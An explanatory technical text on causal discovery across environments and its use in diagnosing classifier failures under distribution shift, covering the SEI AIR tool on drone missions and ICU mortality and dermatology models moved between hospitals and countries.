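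Adding a context variable $C$ that records which base each mission came from removes the false edge between ice and payload, because the two are independent given $C$. An ordinary independence test can then also check whether a mechanism changes between scenarios, because a conditional distribution $P(V \mid S)$ is the same in every scenario exactly when $V$ is independent of $C$ given $S$. If no set of other variables makes $V$ independent of $C$, the algorithm keeps an edge between them, which marks $V$'s mechanism as one that changes.

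The table below applies this to ice and fuel use, with invented numbers and two versions of base B.

| | Base A | Base B, same mechanism | Base B, changed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights with ice | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| High fuel use among flights with ice | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| High fuel use among flights without ice | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| High fuel use among all flights | 25% | 45% | 55% |

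Fuel use is higher at B in both versions. In the first, it is independent of the base given ice, so the graph is $C$ → ice → fuel use and only the amount of ice has changed. In the second, flights with ice use more fuel at B than at A, so there is also an arrow from $C$ to fuel use. That arrow does not identify the physical cause, which might be weaker motors at B or stronger winds that nobody recorded.

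### Joint Causal Inference

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, turned this idea into a general framework. The analyst adds one or more context variables, such as base and season, pools all the data, and runs a standard causal discovery algorithm with background knowledge about the context. They do not need to know which variables each context variable affects. With an algorithm such as FCI, the framework allows for hidden common causes of the measured variables.

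It always assumes that a single causal model describes the context and the measured variables together. Three further assumptions are optional:

- **Exogeneity:** no measured variable affects the context. This fails if the context is a treatment that a doctor chose after seeing the measurements.
- **Randomized context:** no hidden variable affects both the context and the measured variables.
- **Generic context:** the algorithm treats the context variables as linked by hidden common causes and does not try to find arrows among them. This saves computation and is harmless if the first two assumptions hold and the context variables have no conditional independences among themselves.

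Under exogeneity and randomization, any edge between a context variable and a measured variable must be an arrow from the context variable to the measured one. A randomized trial is the simplest case, with treatment as the context variable and the patient's outcome as the only measured variable. If treatment and outcome are dependent, treatment affects the outcome. Testing for independence within each group separately cannot reveal this, because treatment does not vary within a group.

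Randomization is harder to justify than exogeneity. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who flips a coin to decide which plants receive sugar dissolved in water and which receive nothing. An analyst who records only the sugar will conclude that sugar makes plants grow, even if the water is the cause. Operating scenarios pose the same problem, because two bases rarely differ in just one respect. If an analyst labels the context "de-icing equipment" when the crews differ as well, the graph will show the crews' effect as an effect of the equipment.

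### Directions from changing mechanisms

Huang and colleagues' method, CD-NOD, also adds a context variable $C$, which can be a scenario label or the time of each record. It first finds the edges as PC does, treating $C$ as one more variable that can have edges and belong to separating sets.

In the chain with different de-icing equipment and targets, this leaves the three true edges plus edges linking $C$ to ice and success. CD-NOD then points the edges of $C$ outward and uses them to direct the others. Temperature is independent of $C$ without conditioning on ice, so ice must be a collider between them, which gives temperature → ice. Fuel use becomes independent of $C$ only after conditioning on ice, which gives ice → fuel use. This independence does not require conditioning on success, so success is a collider between fuel use and $C$, which gives fuel use → success. Without humidity,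 PC could not direct any of these edges from a single base, but CD-NOD can because it uses the differences between bases.

These rules do not apply when the mechanisms at both ends of an edge change. CD-NOD then compares how the two mechanisms vary across scenarios. For the true direction, changes in $P(\text{cause})$ should be unrelated to changes in $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$, while the corresponding quantities for the wrong direction usually change together. Huang and colleagues describe this step as a heuristic. It needs many scenarios or a long period of data, because two bases provide only one change to compare.

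The method assumes faithfulness and no selection bias. It also assumes that any hidden common cause is constant within a scenario or varies smoothly with time. A base's permanent equipment meets that last condition, but storms that come and go between flights do not. Huang and colleagues use a kernel-based test that can detect dependences of any shape, and they warn that partial correlations may miss the dependence on $C$.

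### Assuming that few mechanisms change

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that a distribution shift usually comes from changes in only a few mechanisms. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that with two variables and no hidden confounding, a change in just one mechanism is enough to reveal the causal direction.

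The first version of base B in the table illustrates the proof. In the correct graph, ice causes fuel use, and only the frequency of ice differs between the bases. If fuel use caused ice instead, both the frequency of high fuel use, which rises from 25% to 45%, and the frequency of ice among flights with high fuel use, which rises from 28% to 78%, would have to differ.

With more scenarios, pooling can hide this evidence. Suppose A and B differ only in how much ice forms, and A and a third base, D, differ only in how ice affects fuel use. Both mechanisms change across the three bases, so the context variable has arrows to both ice and fuel use, and CD-NOD's simple rules cannot direct the edge between them. Perry and colleagues instead compare scenarios in pairs. For each candidate graph, their Mechanism Shift Score adds up how many conditional distributions change in each pair. The score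 is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for ice → fuel use and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for the reverse.

The true graph always has the lowest possible score, and with enough scenarios and few mechanisms changing between them, it is very likely to be the only graph with that score. If most mechanisms change between every pair of scenarios, the method identifies no more than the equivalence class. It is plausible that few mechanisms change when a base replaces one piece of equipment, but less so between two hospitals that differ in patients, staff, devices and record-keeping.

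### Scenarios that depend on the measured variables

The exogeneity assumption fails in the first section's example, where the command centre chose a base according to the mission's region. The true arrow runs from region to base, but a method that points every edge of $C$ outward would reverse it and give the wrong result that the base changes the mechanism of region. Joint Causal Inference allows the analyst to drop this assumption and let the algorithm direct the edge if the data determine its direction.

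*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this, where the context is endogenous, meaning that measured variables affect it. In its example, the context is whether soil is wet or dry. Rain and latent heat flow both influence soil moisture, so soil moisture is a collider, and restricting the analysis to dry soil produces a false correlation between rain and heat flow. Pooling wet and dry soil avoids this selection bias, but the resulting graph cannot show that one of the links exists only when the soil is dry.

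For each possible separating set, the algorithm tests independence on the pooled data when it can and within one context otherwise. It recovers which edges exist in each context, assuming that there are no hidden confounders, that there are no cycles within a context, and that the context variable is directly involved whenever a link appears or disappears. The algorithm showed some limitations in tests on simulated data.

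A link can also seem to disappear because one context lacks the relevant data. If temperature affects icing only below freezing, the two will appear unrelated in data from summer flights, even though the physics is the same as in winter. A classifier trained on summer flights would then need winter data, but it would not need a correction for a changed mechanism.

### Predictors that stay valid across scenarios

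Repairing a classifier may not require the whole graph. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, which looks only for the direct causes of the outcome. The outcome's distribution given all of its direct causes is the same in every scenario, as long as the outcome's mechanism does not change and no hidden variable confounds it. The method tests every subset of the candidate variables for this invariance and returns the variables common to all subsets that pass. For a yes/no outcome, one possible test fits a single logistic regression to all the data and checks whether its average error is the same in each scenario.

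Suppose the candidate causes of mission success are ice, fuel use and the warning light that responds to ice. If the bases differ in how much ice forms and how sensitive the lights are, every subset that contains ice or fuel use passes. The subsets {ice} and {fuel use} have no variable in common, so the method returns no cause. If the drones at one base also have weaker motors, only subsets that contain fuel use pass, and the method correctly returns fuel use. The result therefore depends on where the scenarios differ. With data from only one scenario, the method never identifies a cause.

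This caution gives the method a guarantee that does not require faithfulness. If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, the returned set contains only direct causes. This holds because the true set of causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it passes, it must contain every variable common to all passing subsets.

The tests indicate which features to drop or replace when repairing a classifier, such as the warning light in one that relies on it alone. But the returned set may be too small for good predictions, because it is designed to avoid naming false causes. A better choice for a classifier is the most accurate subset that passed, which may include stable effects of the outcome. Including effects matters in diagnosis, where symptoms are effects of the disease and a classifier without them may have little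 information to predict from.

Testing every subset is also slow, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) avoids the full search for classifiers that predict "yes" only if a record satisfies every rule in a list. Its algorithm rejects a candidate rule if the outcome still depends on the scenario among the records that the rule would newly classify as "no". It stops adding rules when the outcome no longer depends on the scenario among the remaining records. The paper proves that if the tests are right and the scenario affects the features but not the outcome's mechanism, the finished classifier uses all the direct causes and none of the outcome's effects. On real data, the algorithm tended to find more of the causes than the original version, which ignores scenarios.

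### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

Harder targets change the chance of success at every level of fuel use. Invariant causal prediction will then usually find no subset of variables that passes its invariance test, and return nothing. If the outcome's mechanism changes in only a few scenarios, Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test that requires invariance only across the rest. This test can still identify the causes, but it does not give correct predictions for the scenarios where the mechanism changed.

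Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, address that problem for a new scenario where the features are available but the outcomes are not. They look for an effect of the outcome, $R$, whose own mechanism stays the same. For a suitable set of features $X$,

$$E[R \mid X=x] = \sum_y E[R \mid X=x, Y=y]\; P(Y=y \mid X=x).$$

Estimating the left side in the new scenario does not require outcomes. The first factor on the right comes from the old scenarios, where outcomes were recorded. Solving the equation gives the new $P(Y \mid X)$.

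For example, suppose crews file an incident report after 90% of failed flights and 10% of successful ones, regardless of fuel use. A new base takes weeks to confirm whether a flight failed, but 42% of its flights with high fuel use have led to a report. If $p$ is the probability of failure on such flights, then $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.42$, so $p = 0.4$.

The method works only if $R$ responds differently to different outcomes, since otherwise the equation has no unique solution. It also assumes that the mechanism of $R$ is the same in the new scenario, which the analyst cannot fully check without outcomes. If crews at the new base file reports after 20% of successful missions, the true probability of failure is 0.31 and the estimate of 0.4 is too high. Goddard and Xiang tested a classifier built on this principle in simulations and on a light tunnel, an optical apparatus whose mechanisms experimenters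 can change. The classifier consistently outperformed the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with.

### From the changed mechanism to the repair

The right repair depends on which mechanism changed and on which features the classifier uses.

| Changed mechanism | Consequence for the classifier | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A direct cause of the outcome that the classifier uses, with no other relevant change | $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same, but the mix of cases differs | Reweight if the model fits the new mix poorly |
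| A cause that the classifier does not use | $P(Y \mid X)$ may change | Add that variable as a feature, or retrain |
| An effect or correlate of the outcome that the classifier relies on | $P(Y \mid X)$ usually changes | Drop the feature, or correct its measurement |
| The outcome itself | $P(Y \mid X)$ usually changes | Retrain on new outcomes, or adapt through a stable effect |

Reweighting multiplies the influence of each training record by the ratio of how common its features are in the new scenario to how common they are in the old one. To adapt a classifier from scenario A, where 10% of flights have ice, to scenario B, where 50% do, a developer would give flights with ice a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.56. Reweighting changes nothing if the classifier already predicts correctly both with and without ice. It helps when the model is too simple to fit both groups and has to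 favour one. No weighting can help with conditions missing from the training data.

In the second version of base B, ice raises fuel use more than it does at A. A classifier trained on A's records to predict success from ice alone therefore overestimates the chance of success for flights with ice at B, and reweighting those records by the amount of ice cannot correct this. Developers could retrain the classifier on outcomes from B. If success depends on fuel use in the same way at both bases, they could instead add fuel use as a feature and train on A's records alone, provided those records cover the levels of fuel use that occur at B.

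## The AIR tool: checking a drone-mission classifier against causal estimates

Developers have to notice that a classifier's predictions are wrong for the new scenario before they can choose a repair, and ideally before anyone acts on the predictions. The AI Robustness (AIR) tool is meant to help them detect these errors. It learns a causal graph from past records, uses the graph to estimate how much a change of scenario affects the outcome, and compares that estimate with the change the classifier predicts.

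The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research and development centre at Carnegie Mellon University, built AIR in a project led by Linda Parker Gates. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering sponsors the project to bring the tool to AI users across the US Department of Defense, according to the announcement of SEI's May 2024 webcast, *Can You Rely on Your AI?*. *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) explains the method and demonstrates it on drone missions. In September 2024, Testa described the tool as a work in progress and invited partners to test it. SEI announced a further talk at its research review that November (Software Engineering Institute, 2024). AIR is free and open source, and SEI is looking for Defense Department partners to use it and give feedback, according to Carnegie Mellon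 University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust*. Three project members discussed AIR in SEI's podcast episode *From Data to Performance* (2025), released that November.

### The drone missions and the knowledge file

In Testa's demonstration, a Defense Department unit flies drones to photograph locations of interest. It has two bases, "Home" and "Away", and wants to predict from the starting base whether a mission will get its images. The unit trained several classifiers and kept the one that performed best. But that classifier sometimes seemed biased, because its predictions suggested that the choice of base made little difference.

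AIR needs five inputs. The data are usually the processed file on which the developers trained the classifier. The user names a scenario variable, here `scenario_main_base`, and an outcome variable, here `images_acquired`. The user also supplies the classifier, either as a saved model or as an average effect already calculated from it. The remaining input is a knowledge file, which sorts the variables into tiers, with causes before effects. The file for the drone missions has nine levels:

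| Level | Variables |
|---|---|
| 0 | mission_urgency |
| 1 | region_sensitivity |
| 2 | scenario_main_base |
| 3 | A_B_dist, A_dist |
| 4 | altitude, heavy_winds, humidity, temp |
| 5 | bird_strike, speed_avg |
| 6 | fuel_consumed, ice_accrual |
| 7 | hard_landing, ice_sublimation |
| 8 | image_A_captured, image_B_captured, mission_duration, images_acquired |

These 19 variables form 171 pairs, and in 155 of them the two variables are on different levels. The knowledge file therefore fixes the direction of almost every possible edge before the algorithm runs. The algorithm then uses the data to determine which variables share an edge, so the graph is partly learned and partly specified by experts.

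### From the graph to two estimates

AIR's first step is causal discovery, for which Testa refers readers to the program Tetrad. In the second step, identification, AIR uses the graph to find two alternative adjustment sets, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, either of which should be enough on its own. In the demonstration, $Z_1$ is region sensitivity and $Z_2$ is mission urgency.

A graph in which either variable is enough on its own has to route all the confounding through both of them. For example, urgent missions might go to more sensitive regions, region sensitivity might determine the base, and urgency might affect success because crews have less time to prepare. The back-door path is then

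base ← region sensitivity ← mission urgency → success,

and conditioning on either variable blocks it. If region sensitivity also affected success directly, adjusting for urgency alone would not be enough.

The knowledge file largely determined which variables AIR would identify. Every back-door path starts with an arrow into the base, and only mission urgency and region sensitivity are on earlier levels than the base. AIR therefore could not have identified any other recorded variable as a cause of the choice of base, regardless of the data.

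In the third step, AIR estimates the average causal effect of the scenario on the outcome twice, once with each adjustment set, and calculates a confidence interval for each estimate. Testa expresses the effect as a risk difference, which here is the success rate if all missions flew from Home minus the rate if all flew from Away.

### Targeted and doubly robust estimation

Testa doesn't name an estimator in his description of the third step. For further reading on estimation, he lists the tlverse handbook, a guide to targeted learning software. The central method of targeted learning is targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE). AIR may well use TMLE, but the reading list isn't enough to confirm it.

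TMLE is doubly robust, which helps with a weakness of a simpler approach. In that approach, an analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from the scenario and the adjustment variables, sets every record's scenario to each value in turn, and averages the predictions for each value. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) estimates effects with such models, called S-learners. If the outcome model is wrong, its errors pass directly into the estimate.

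A doubly robust estimator adds a model of how cases come to be in each scenario. For drone missions, this assignment model gives the probability $\hat e_a(z)$ that a mission with adjustment variables $z$ flies from base $a$. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), the standard example, estimates the success rate if every mission flew from base $a$ as

$$\hat\psi_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu_a(z_i) + \frac{\mathbf 1[x_i=a]}{\hat e_a(z_i)}\,\bigl(y_i-\hat\mu_a(z_i)\bigr)\right].$$

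Here $\hat\mu_a(z)$ is the outcome model's predicted success rate, $x_i$ is the base that mission $i$ flew from, and $y_i$ is 1 if the mission succeeded and 0 if it failed. The second term corrects the predictions using the errors seen at base $a$. It gives more weight to missions of a type that base $a$ seldom flies, because each one represents many similar missions flown from other bases.

The invented bases A and B from the first section, where A gets most of the easy regions, show how the correction works. The table gives the estimates from unlimited data. The wrong outcome model ignores region and predicts 0.82 for every mission from A and 0.48 for every mission from B. The wrong assignment model gives every mission a 50% chance of flying from each base.

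| Outcome model | Assignment model | Success rate, all from A | Success rate, all from B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

When only the outcome model is wrong, the average error at A is +0.08 in easy regions and −0.32 in hard ones. The two types of region are equally common among all missions, so the weights make them count equally. The correction is therefore −0.12, which lowers the estimate from 0.82 to 0.70. When only the assignment model is wrong, the weights are wrong too, but the errors average zero in each region, so the correction is zero.

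TMLE uses the same two models but adjusts the outcome model before averaging its predictions. It shifts each prediction for base $a$, on the log-odds scale, by an amount proportional to $1/\hat e_a(z)$, and chooses the size of the shift that best fits the data. If only the outcome model is wrong, A's predicted success rates become 0.78 in easy regions and 0.62 in hard ones. These differ from the true rates of 0.90 and 0.50, but their average of 0.70 is correct. TMLE averages probabilities, so its estimated success rates always lie between 0 and 1, whereas AIPW's can fall outside that range in small samples.

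For either method, an approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of missions and $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual missions' contributions to the estimated difference. In the example, with both models right, $s$ is about 1.11, so the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15 with 2,000 missions and from −0.05 to 0.25 with 200.

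Weighting can make the estimate unreliable when a base rarely flies some type of mission. Base B flies 20% of the missions to easy regions, so each of its flights there has a weight of 5. If it flew only 2% of them, the weight would be 50, and a few flights could determine the estimate. Double robustness also doesn't protect against a wrong graph. If the adjustment set lacks a confounder, neither model can adjust for it.

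### Where the classifier falls

AIR plots the classifier's own predicted risk difference beside the two intervals. Testa reads the result as follows:

| Classifier's risk difference | Testa's verdict |
|---|---|
| Inside both intervals | The model is functioning as intended |
| Inside the $Z_1$ interval only | Probably fine, but consider checking the $Z_2$ data |
| Inside the $Z_2$ interval only | Probably fine, but consider checking the $Z_1$ data |
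| Outside both intervals | Significant bias; check the data for both sets |

The drone classifier's value fell outside both intervals. Testa concludes that the mission planner should be wary of the classifier's predictions for this use, and he recommends focusing on region sensitivity and mission urgency when retraining it. His written conclusions don't include the limits of the intervals or the classifier's value, so a reader can't tell from them how far outside the intervals it fell.

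Sample size can change whether a classifier passes the check. Suppose a classifier, much like the one in the demonstration, predicts that the base makes no difference, which is a risk difference of 0. In the example, 0 lies outside the interval estimated from 2,000 missions but inside the one estimated from 200. So with few records, a classifier may pass only because the intervals are wide.

The intermediate verdicts are also too lenient. If both adjustment sets are valid, they estimate the same quantity, so their estimates should differ only because of sampling error and imperfect models. Intervals that lie far apart suggest that the graph is wrong. In the path above, urgency might also influence the choice of base directly. Adjusting for region sensitivity would then give a biased estimate, because the new back-door path bypasses it, although adjusting for urgency would still work. A classifier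 that agreed only with the biased estimate would be "probably fine" under Testa's rule despite being wrong about the effect. Users should therefore compare the two intervals with each other before comparing the classifier with either.

### Accurate classifiers that fail the check

In lecture notes from the University of Oxford, whether a patient is at high risk of complications during surgery is a predictive question, not a causal one. Whether a drone mission from Home will succeed is also a predictive question. A classifier can answer it correctly and still be wrong about the causal question of whether the same mission would be more likely to succeed from Home than from Away.

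The base-only classifier from the first section is an example. Its predicted success rates are exactly right as long as the command centre keeps its rule for assigning missions, but its risk difference of 0.34 is far outside the interval from 0.05 to 0.15, so AIR would report significant bias. If the rule stays the same, a planner could ignore this warning when forecasting how many of next month's missions will succeed, but not when choosing a base, because the classifier greatly exaggerates the advantage of A.

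The check is also useful when somebody else may change the assignments. AIR could have used the old records alone to warn of the problem before the swap in the first section, when monitoring accuracy would not have exposed it. Testa's advice about retraining works well here. A classifier that also uses region predicts an advantage of 0.10 for A in each region, which is inside the interval, and its probabilities remain correct after the swap.

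An accurate classifier can also fail because of how the user calculates its risk difference. Testa does not specify the calculation, and AIR accepts a value that the user has already calculated. The user could compare the average prediction for missions from Home with the average for missions from Away, but this mixes the effect of the base with confounding. The user could instead switch the base in each record, keep the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the prediction. This removes the confounding but can also remove part of the effect.

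Suppose that Away is farther from the targets than Home, that the base affects success only through distance, and that flying from Home raises the success rate by 0.10. A good classifier that uses distance doesn't also need to use the base, so switching only the base changes its predictions by 0. AIR's estimate includes the effect through distance because the adjustment sets do not hold distance fixed. The classifier's change of 0 would therefore fall outside both intervals even if all its predictions were correct.

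This might explain the problem reported in the demonstration, where the classifier seemed to give the base little effect and the data included distances. If so, adding region sensitivity and mission urgency would not close the gap. A fair comparison would change the distance together with the base, using the distance each mission would have flown from the other base.

### Poor classifiers that pass

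A classifier that predicts a success probability of 0.15 for every mission from A and 0.05 for every mission from B has a risk difference of 0.10, in the middle of the interval. It also predicts failure for every mission and is wrong for 65% of them.

The average effect can hide opposite effects for different missions. If A's success rate is 0.30 higher than B's in half the regions and 0.10 lower in the rest, the average effect is again 0.10. A classifier that gives A an advantage of 0.10 everywhere would pass, but it would recommend the wrong base for half the missions. Running AIR separately for each type of region could reveal this, but with fewer missions in each run, the intervals would be wider.

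*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) proposes a more direct measure of performance under changed assignments. The analyst adds the classifier's decision to the causal graph as a node, lists the interventions that seem plausible, and computes the classifier's worst performance over all of them. The paper proves that this computation is no harder, in terms of complexity theory, than the standard problem of finding the most probable values of some variables in a probabilistic graph given the values of others.

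The measure clearly separates the two classifiers for bases A and B. If the command centre could adopt any rule that assigns missions by region, the worst rule for the base-only classifier would send every easy mission to B and every hard one to A, reducing the classifier's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.35. Under the same rule, the accuracy of the classifier that uses both base and region falls only from 0.73 to 0.65, and no other rule is worse for it. This calculation requires more detailed data than AIR's single average effect because it uses a success rate for every combination of base and region.

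### Confounders that mislead both intervals

Using two adjustment sets provides little protection against a common cause that is missing from both. The knowledge file for the drone missions may create this problem. It places heavy winds on level 4 and the base on level 2, so AIR cannot draw an arrow from wind to base. If planners check the weather before choosing a base, wind affects both the choice and the chance of success. Wind would then be a confounder that neither adjustment set contains, even though the data include it.

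A confounder that nobody recorded is harder to deal with. Suppose flying from Home truly raises the success rate by 0.10. For every combination of region sensitivity and mission urgency, planners had precise information about the target's location for 80% of the missions they sent from Home and 30% of those they sent from Away. If precise information raises the success rate by 0.20 at either base, both of AIR's estimates will centre on

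$$0.10 + 0.20 \times (0.80 - 0.30) = 0.20.$$

If the intervals extend 0.05 on either side, a classifier with the correct risk difference of 0.10 would fail, and one with the wrong value of 0.20 would pass. More missions would only narrow both intervals around the wrong value.

Common checks on causal estimates would not detect this. *CauSec* (2026), a study of what affects the performance of tools that search software for vulnerabilities without running it, repeats its estimates with AIPW and logistic regression and then applies several refutation tests. One replaces the supposed cause with a placebo and another replaces the outcome with a dummy; in both, the estimated effect should be close to zero. A third repeats the estimate on random subsets of the data. *CauSec* presents these as tests of stability that do not prove causality. In the drone example, replacing the base with a random label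 would remove any association with success, so the placebo test would give an effect near zero whether or not the original estimate was confounded. Random subsets would all contain the same bias as the full data, so repeating the estimate on them would not reveal it.

A user can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the verdict. In the simple case above, the bias is the confounder's effect on success multiplied by the difference in its frequency between the bases. If a classifier lies 0.12 outside the nearer interval, a confounder that raises success by 0.30 would have to be 40 percentage points more common at one base than the other to account for the gap. Planners may know enough about their decisions to say whether such a factor exists. The calculation requires the numerical intervals, so any report of "significant bias" should include them.

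### Evidence that AIR works

SEI and Carnegie Mellon University describe the tool more confidently than the demonstration warrants. According to the announcement of the 2024 webcast, AIR measures "the overall accuracy of the AI as the underlying environment changes", but comparing risk differences does not measure accuracy. The university says AIR shows whether patterns in data are cause and effect. It can do so only if the graph, including the part supplied by the knowledge file, is correct.

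Neither Testa nor the university reports an independent evaluation or a field trial in which AIR's verdicts proved correct. The demonstration shows that the tool can produce a warning and name variables to check. It does not go on to test whether the classifier performed badly when planners changed the base, or whether retraining it as Testa recommends improved its predictions.

A randomized trial would provide such a test. The unit could choose the base at random for missions that either base could fly, and compare the difference in success rates with AIR's intervals. If the true success rates were 0.70 and 0.60, about 350 missions from each base would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Simulated missions with a known effect would be cheaper, and would show how often the intervals contain the true value. But the simulation's designers would decide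 which common causes to include, so the simulation could not show whether the unit's records omit a common cause.

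## Mortality models moved between hospitals

Hospital records allow a more direct check than the drone demonstration, which did not test how the classifier performed when planners changed the base. Researchers can train a model on one hospital's patients and test it on another's. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, did this with models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They then used FCI, the causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, to look for reasons why performance changed.

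### Training at one hospital and testing at another

The records come from the eICU Collaborative Research Database, which covers US hospitals in a telehealth programme for intensive care in 2014 and 2015. After excluding burns patients, readmissions and some other cases, Singh and colleagues were left with 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals. They compared the ten hospitals with the most stays, and in a second analysis they pooled hospitals into four regions.

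The models were logistic regressions on the 14 features of SAPS II, an established severity score. The features are age, whether the patient came in for elective surgery, six vital signs and six laboratory results, all from the first 24 hours. To avoid giving hospitals with more data an advantage, the researchers drew 1,631 stays from each hospital, or 5,000 from each region, and repeated the procedure on 100 random subsamples.

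AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The calibration slope is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.85 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 87%, and those with a predicted risk of 2% have a true risk of 3.5%. The false negative rate is the share of patients who died whom the model classified as survivors. Singh and colleagues combined African American, Hispanic and Asian patients into one group and compared its false negative rate with that of all other patients.

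The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the results in brackets.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Change in AUC from the training site | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Change in slope from the training site | −0.074 (−0.279 to 0.121) | −0.008 (−0.081 to 0.075) |
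| Gap in false negative rate between racial groups | 0.093 (0.046 to 0.168) | 0.040 (0.018 to 0.074) |

Models typically lost little AUC when moved between hospitals, about the same as in the original validation of SAPS II, but some lost far more. Models from the hospital with the most stays, which also had an unusually low mortality rate, lost a median of 0.087. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found losses of a similar size between two other intensive-care datasets. In one direction of transfer, AUC fell by 0.065 for logistic regression and 0.115 for a neural network, so using a more flexible model did not prevent the loss.

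Singh and colleagues attribute the better results between regions to pooling. But the regional models also had three times as much training data, and a calibration slope below 1 is a common sign of overfitting, which more data reduces. The two explanations are hard to separate in this design.

The racial gaps need similar caution because the table reports absolute differences, which chance alone makes positive. Suppose that in a test set of 1,631 patients, 6% die, 15% belong to the minority group, and the model misses a quarter of the deaths in both groups. The minority group then has about 15 deaths, and the median gap due to chance is about 0.08. For a regional test set of 5,000, it is about 0.05. These figures are close to the reported gaps, although the true share of minority patients varied and was only 3.2% at one hospital.

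For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the false negative rate was 6.4 percentage points higher in the minority group, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4. The paper also reports a p-value of $10^{-5}$, but the test appears to treat the 100 subsamples as independent, even though they come from the same patients and overlap. The study therefore shows that measured gaps vary widely between sites, but is weaker evidence that the models themselves discriminate.

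### The graph that FCI returned

In a statistical test, the data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. Some models still performed better after being moved, so detecting a shift is of little use for predicting whether a model will fail. The size of the shift correlated only weakly with the loss of performance.

To find which variables caused the shifts, Singh and colleagues used Joint Causal Inference with the hospital as the context variable. They also added race to the graph, although the mortality models did not use it. In the graph that FCI learned, the hospital affected all 14 features and the outcome, directly or indirectly. It directly affected age, race, three of the six vital signs (including temperature) and three of the six laboratory measurements. It affected the other vital signs and laboratory measurements only through other variables.

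Arrows pointed from race to four vital signs, four laboratory results and elective surgery. Singh and colleagues connect two of these arrows to earlier research on unequal access to specialized care and on racial differences in blood pressure. When they replaced the hospital with its region, number of beds or teaching status, arrows pointed to many of the same features, but the three attributes together did not account for all the differences between hospitals.

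Four of the nine features with arrows from race also had arrows from the hospital. The researchers infer that the clinical features of each racial group differ between hospitals, and that the relationship a model learns between features and death at one hospital therefore does not apply at another. In the preprint, *Generalizability Challenges of Mortality Risk Prediction Models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2021), they only "postulate" that shifts in race and clinical variables cause the loss of performance.

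### Why the arrows do not explain the loss

An arrow from the hospital to a feature can appear whether or not the feature's relation to death has changed. Suppose patients at hospital B arrive with lower temperatures than those at hospital A, but a given temperature carries the same risk at both. The graph contains hospital → temperature, and a model that fits the relation correctly works at both hospitals. Suppose instead that the patients are alike but B's thermometers read half a degree too low. The graph again contains hospital → temperature, but a model from A now gives wrong risk estimates for B's patients, as in the first section's sepsis example.

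With enough data, FCI could distinguish these cases by the edge between recorded temperature and death. In the first case, the edge would be an arrow into death. In the second, the patient's true temperature is a hidden common cause of the reading and death, so the edge would have an arrowhead at the reading. The paper summarizes its graph as a list of the features that the hospital affects, which omits this information.

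Similarly, race and hospital can both affect a variable without the effect of race differing between hospitals. If average blood pressure is 5 units higher in one racial group and 3 units higher at one hospital, the graph has arrows from both race and hospital to blood pressure. But the difference between the groups could still be the same at every hospital, and so could the risk of death at each blood pressure.

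The word "direct" is a strong reading of FCI's output, where an arrow can also stand for an indirect cause. Singh and colleagues describe the graph as a compact representation of conditional independences and say it should not be used to support claims about treatment effects. They use it to narrow down which features to investigate, and it works well for that, but they did not test whether correcting or removing those features would have improved performance at another hospital.

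### Shifts in a hand-drawn graph

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) also used the Joint Causal Inference framework in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, but they themselves drew the arrows among the medical variables. They used the data to determine only which variables received an arrow from the scenario.

For each variable, the researchers tested whether its distribution given its parents differed between the training and target scenarios. To compare skin conditions in two countries, for example, they weighted the patients so that age and sex were similar in both. If a condition was still more common in one country, they drew an arrow from the scenario to the diagnosis in the causal graph. They could not compare images pixel by pixel, so they compared the outputs of a model that predicts the condition from the image.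 When they compared random samples from the same dataset, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as expected. When they removed some younger acne patients, the tests detected the changes in age and diagnosis and correctly found no change in the images.

The dermatology model learned to recognize 26 skin conditions, plus a category for all others, from US teledermatology cases. Its top three predictions included the true condition in 88.5% of US cases, but in only 79.4% of 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in this accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points in the US to 12.86 in Colombia, where accuracy was lowest for the oldest patients.

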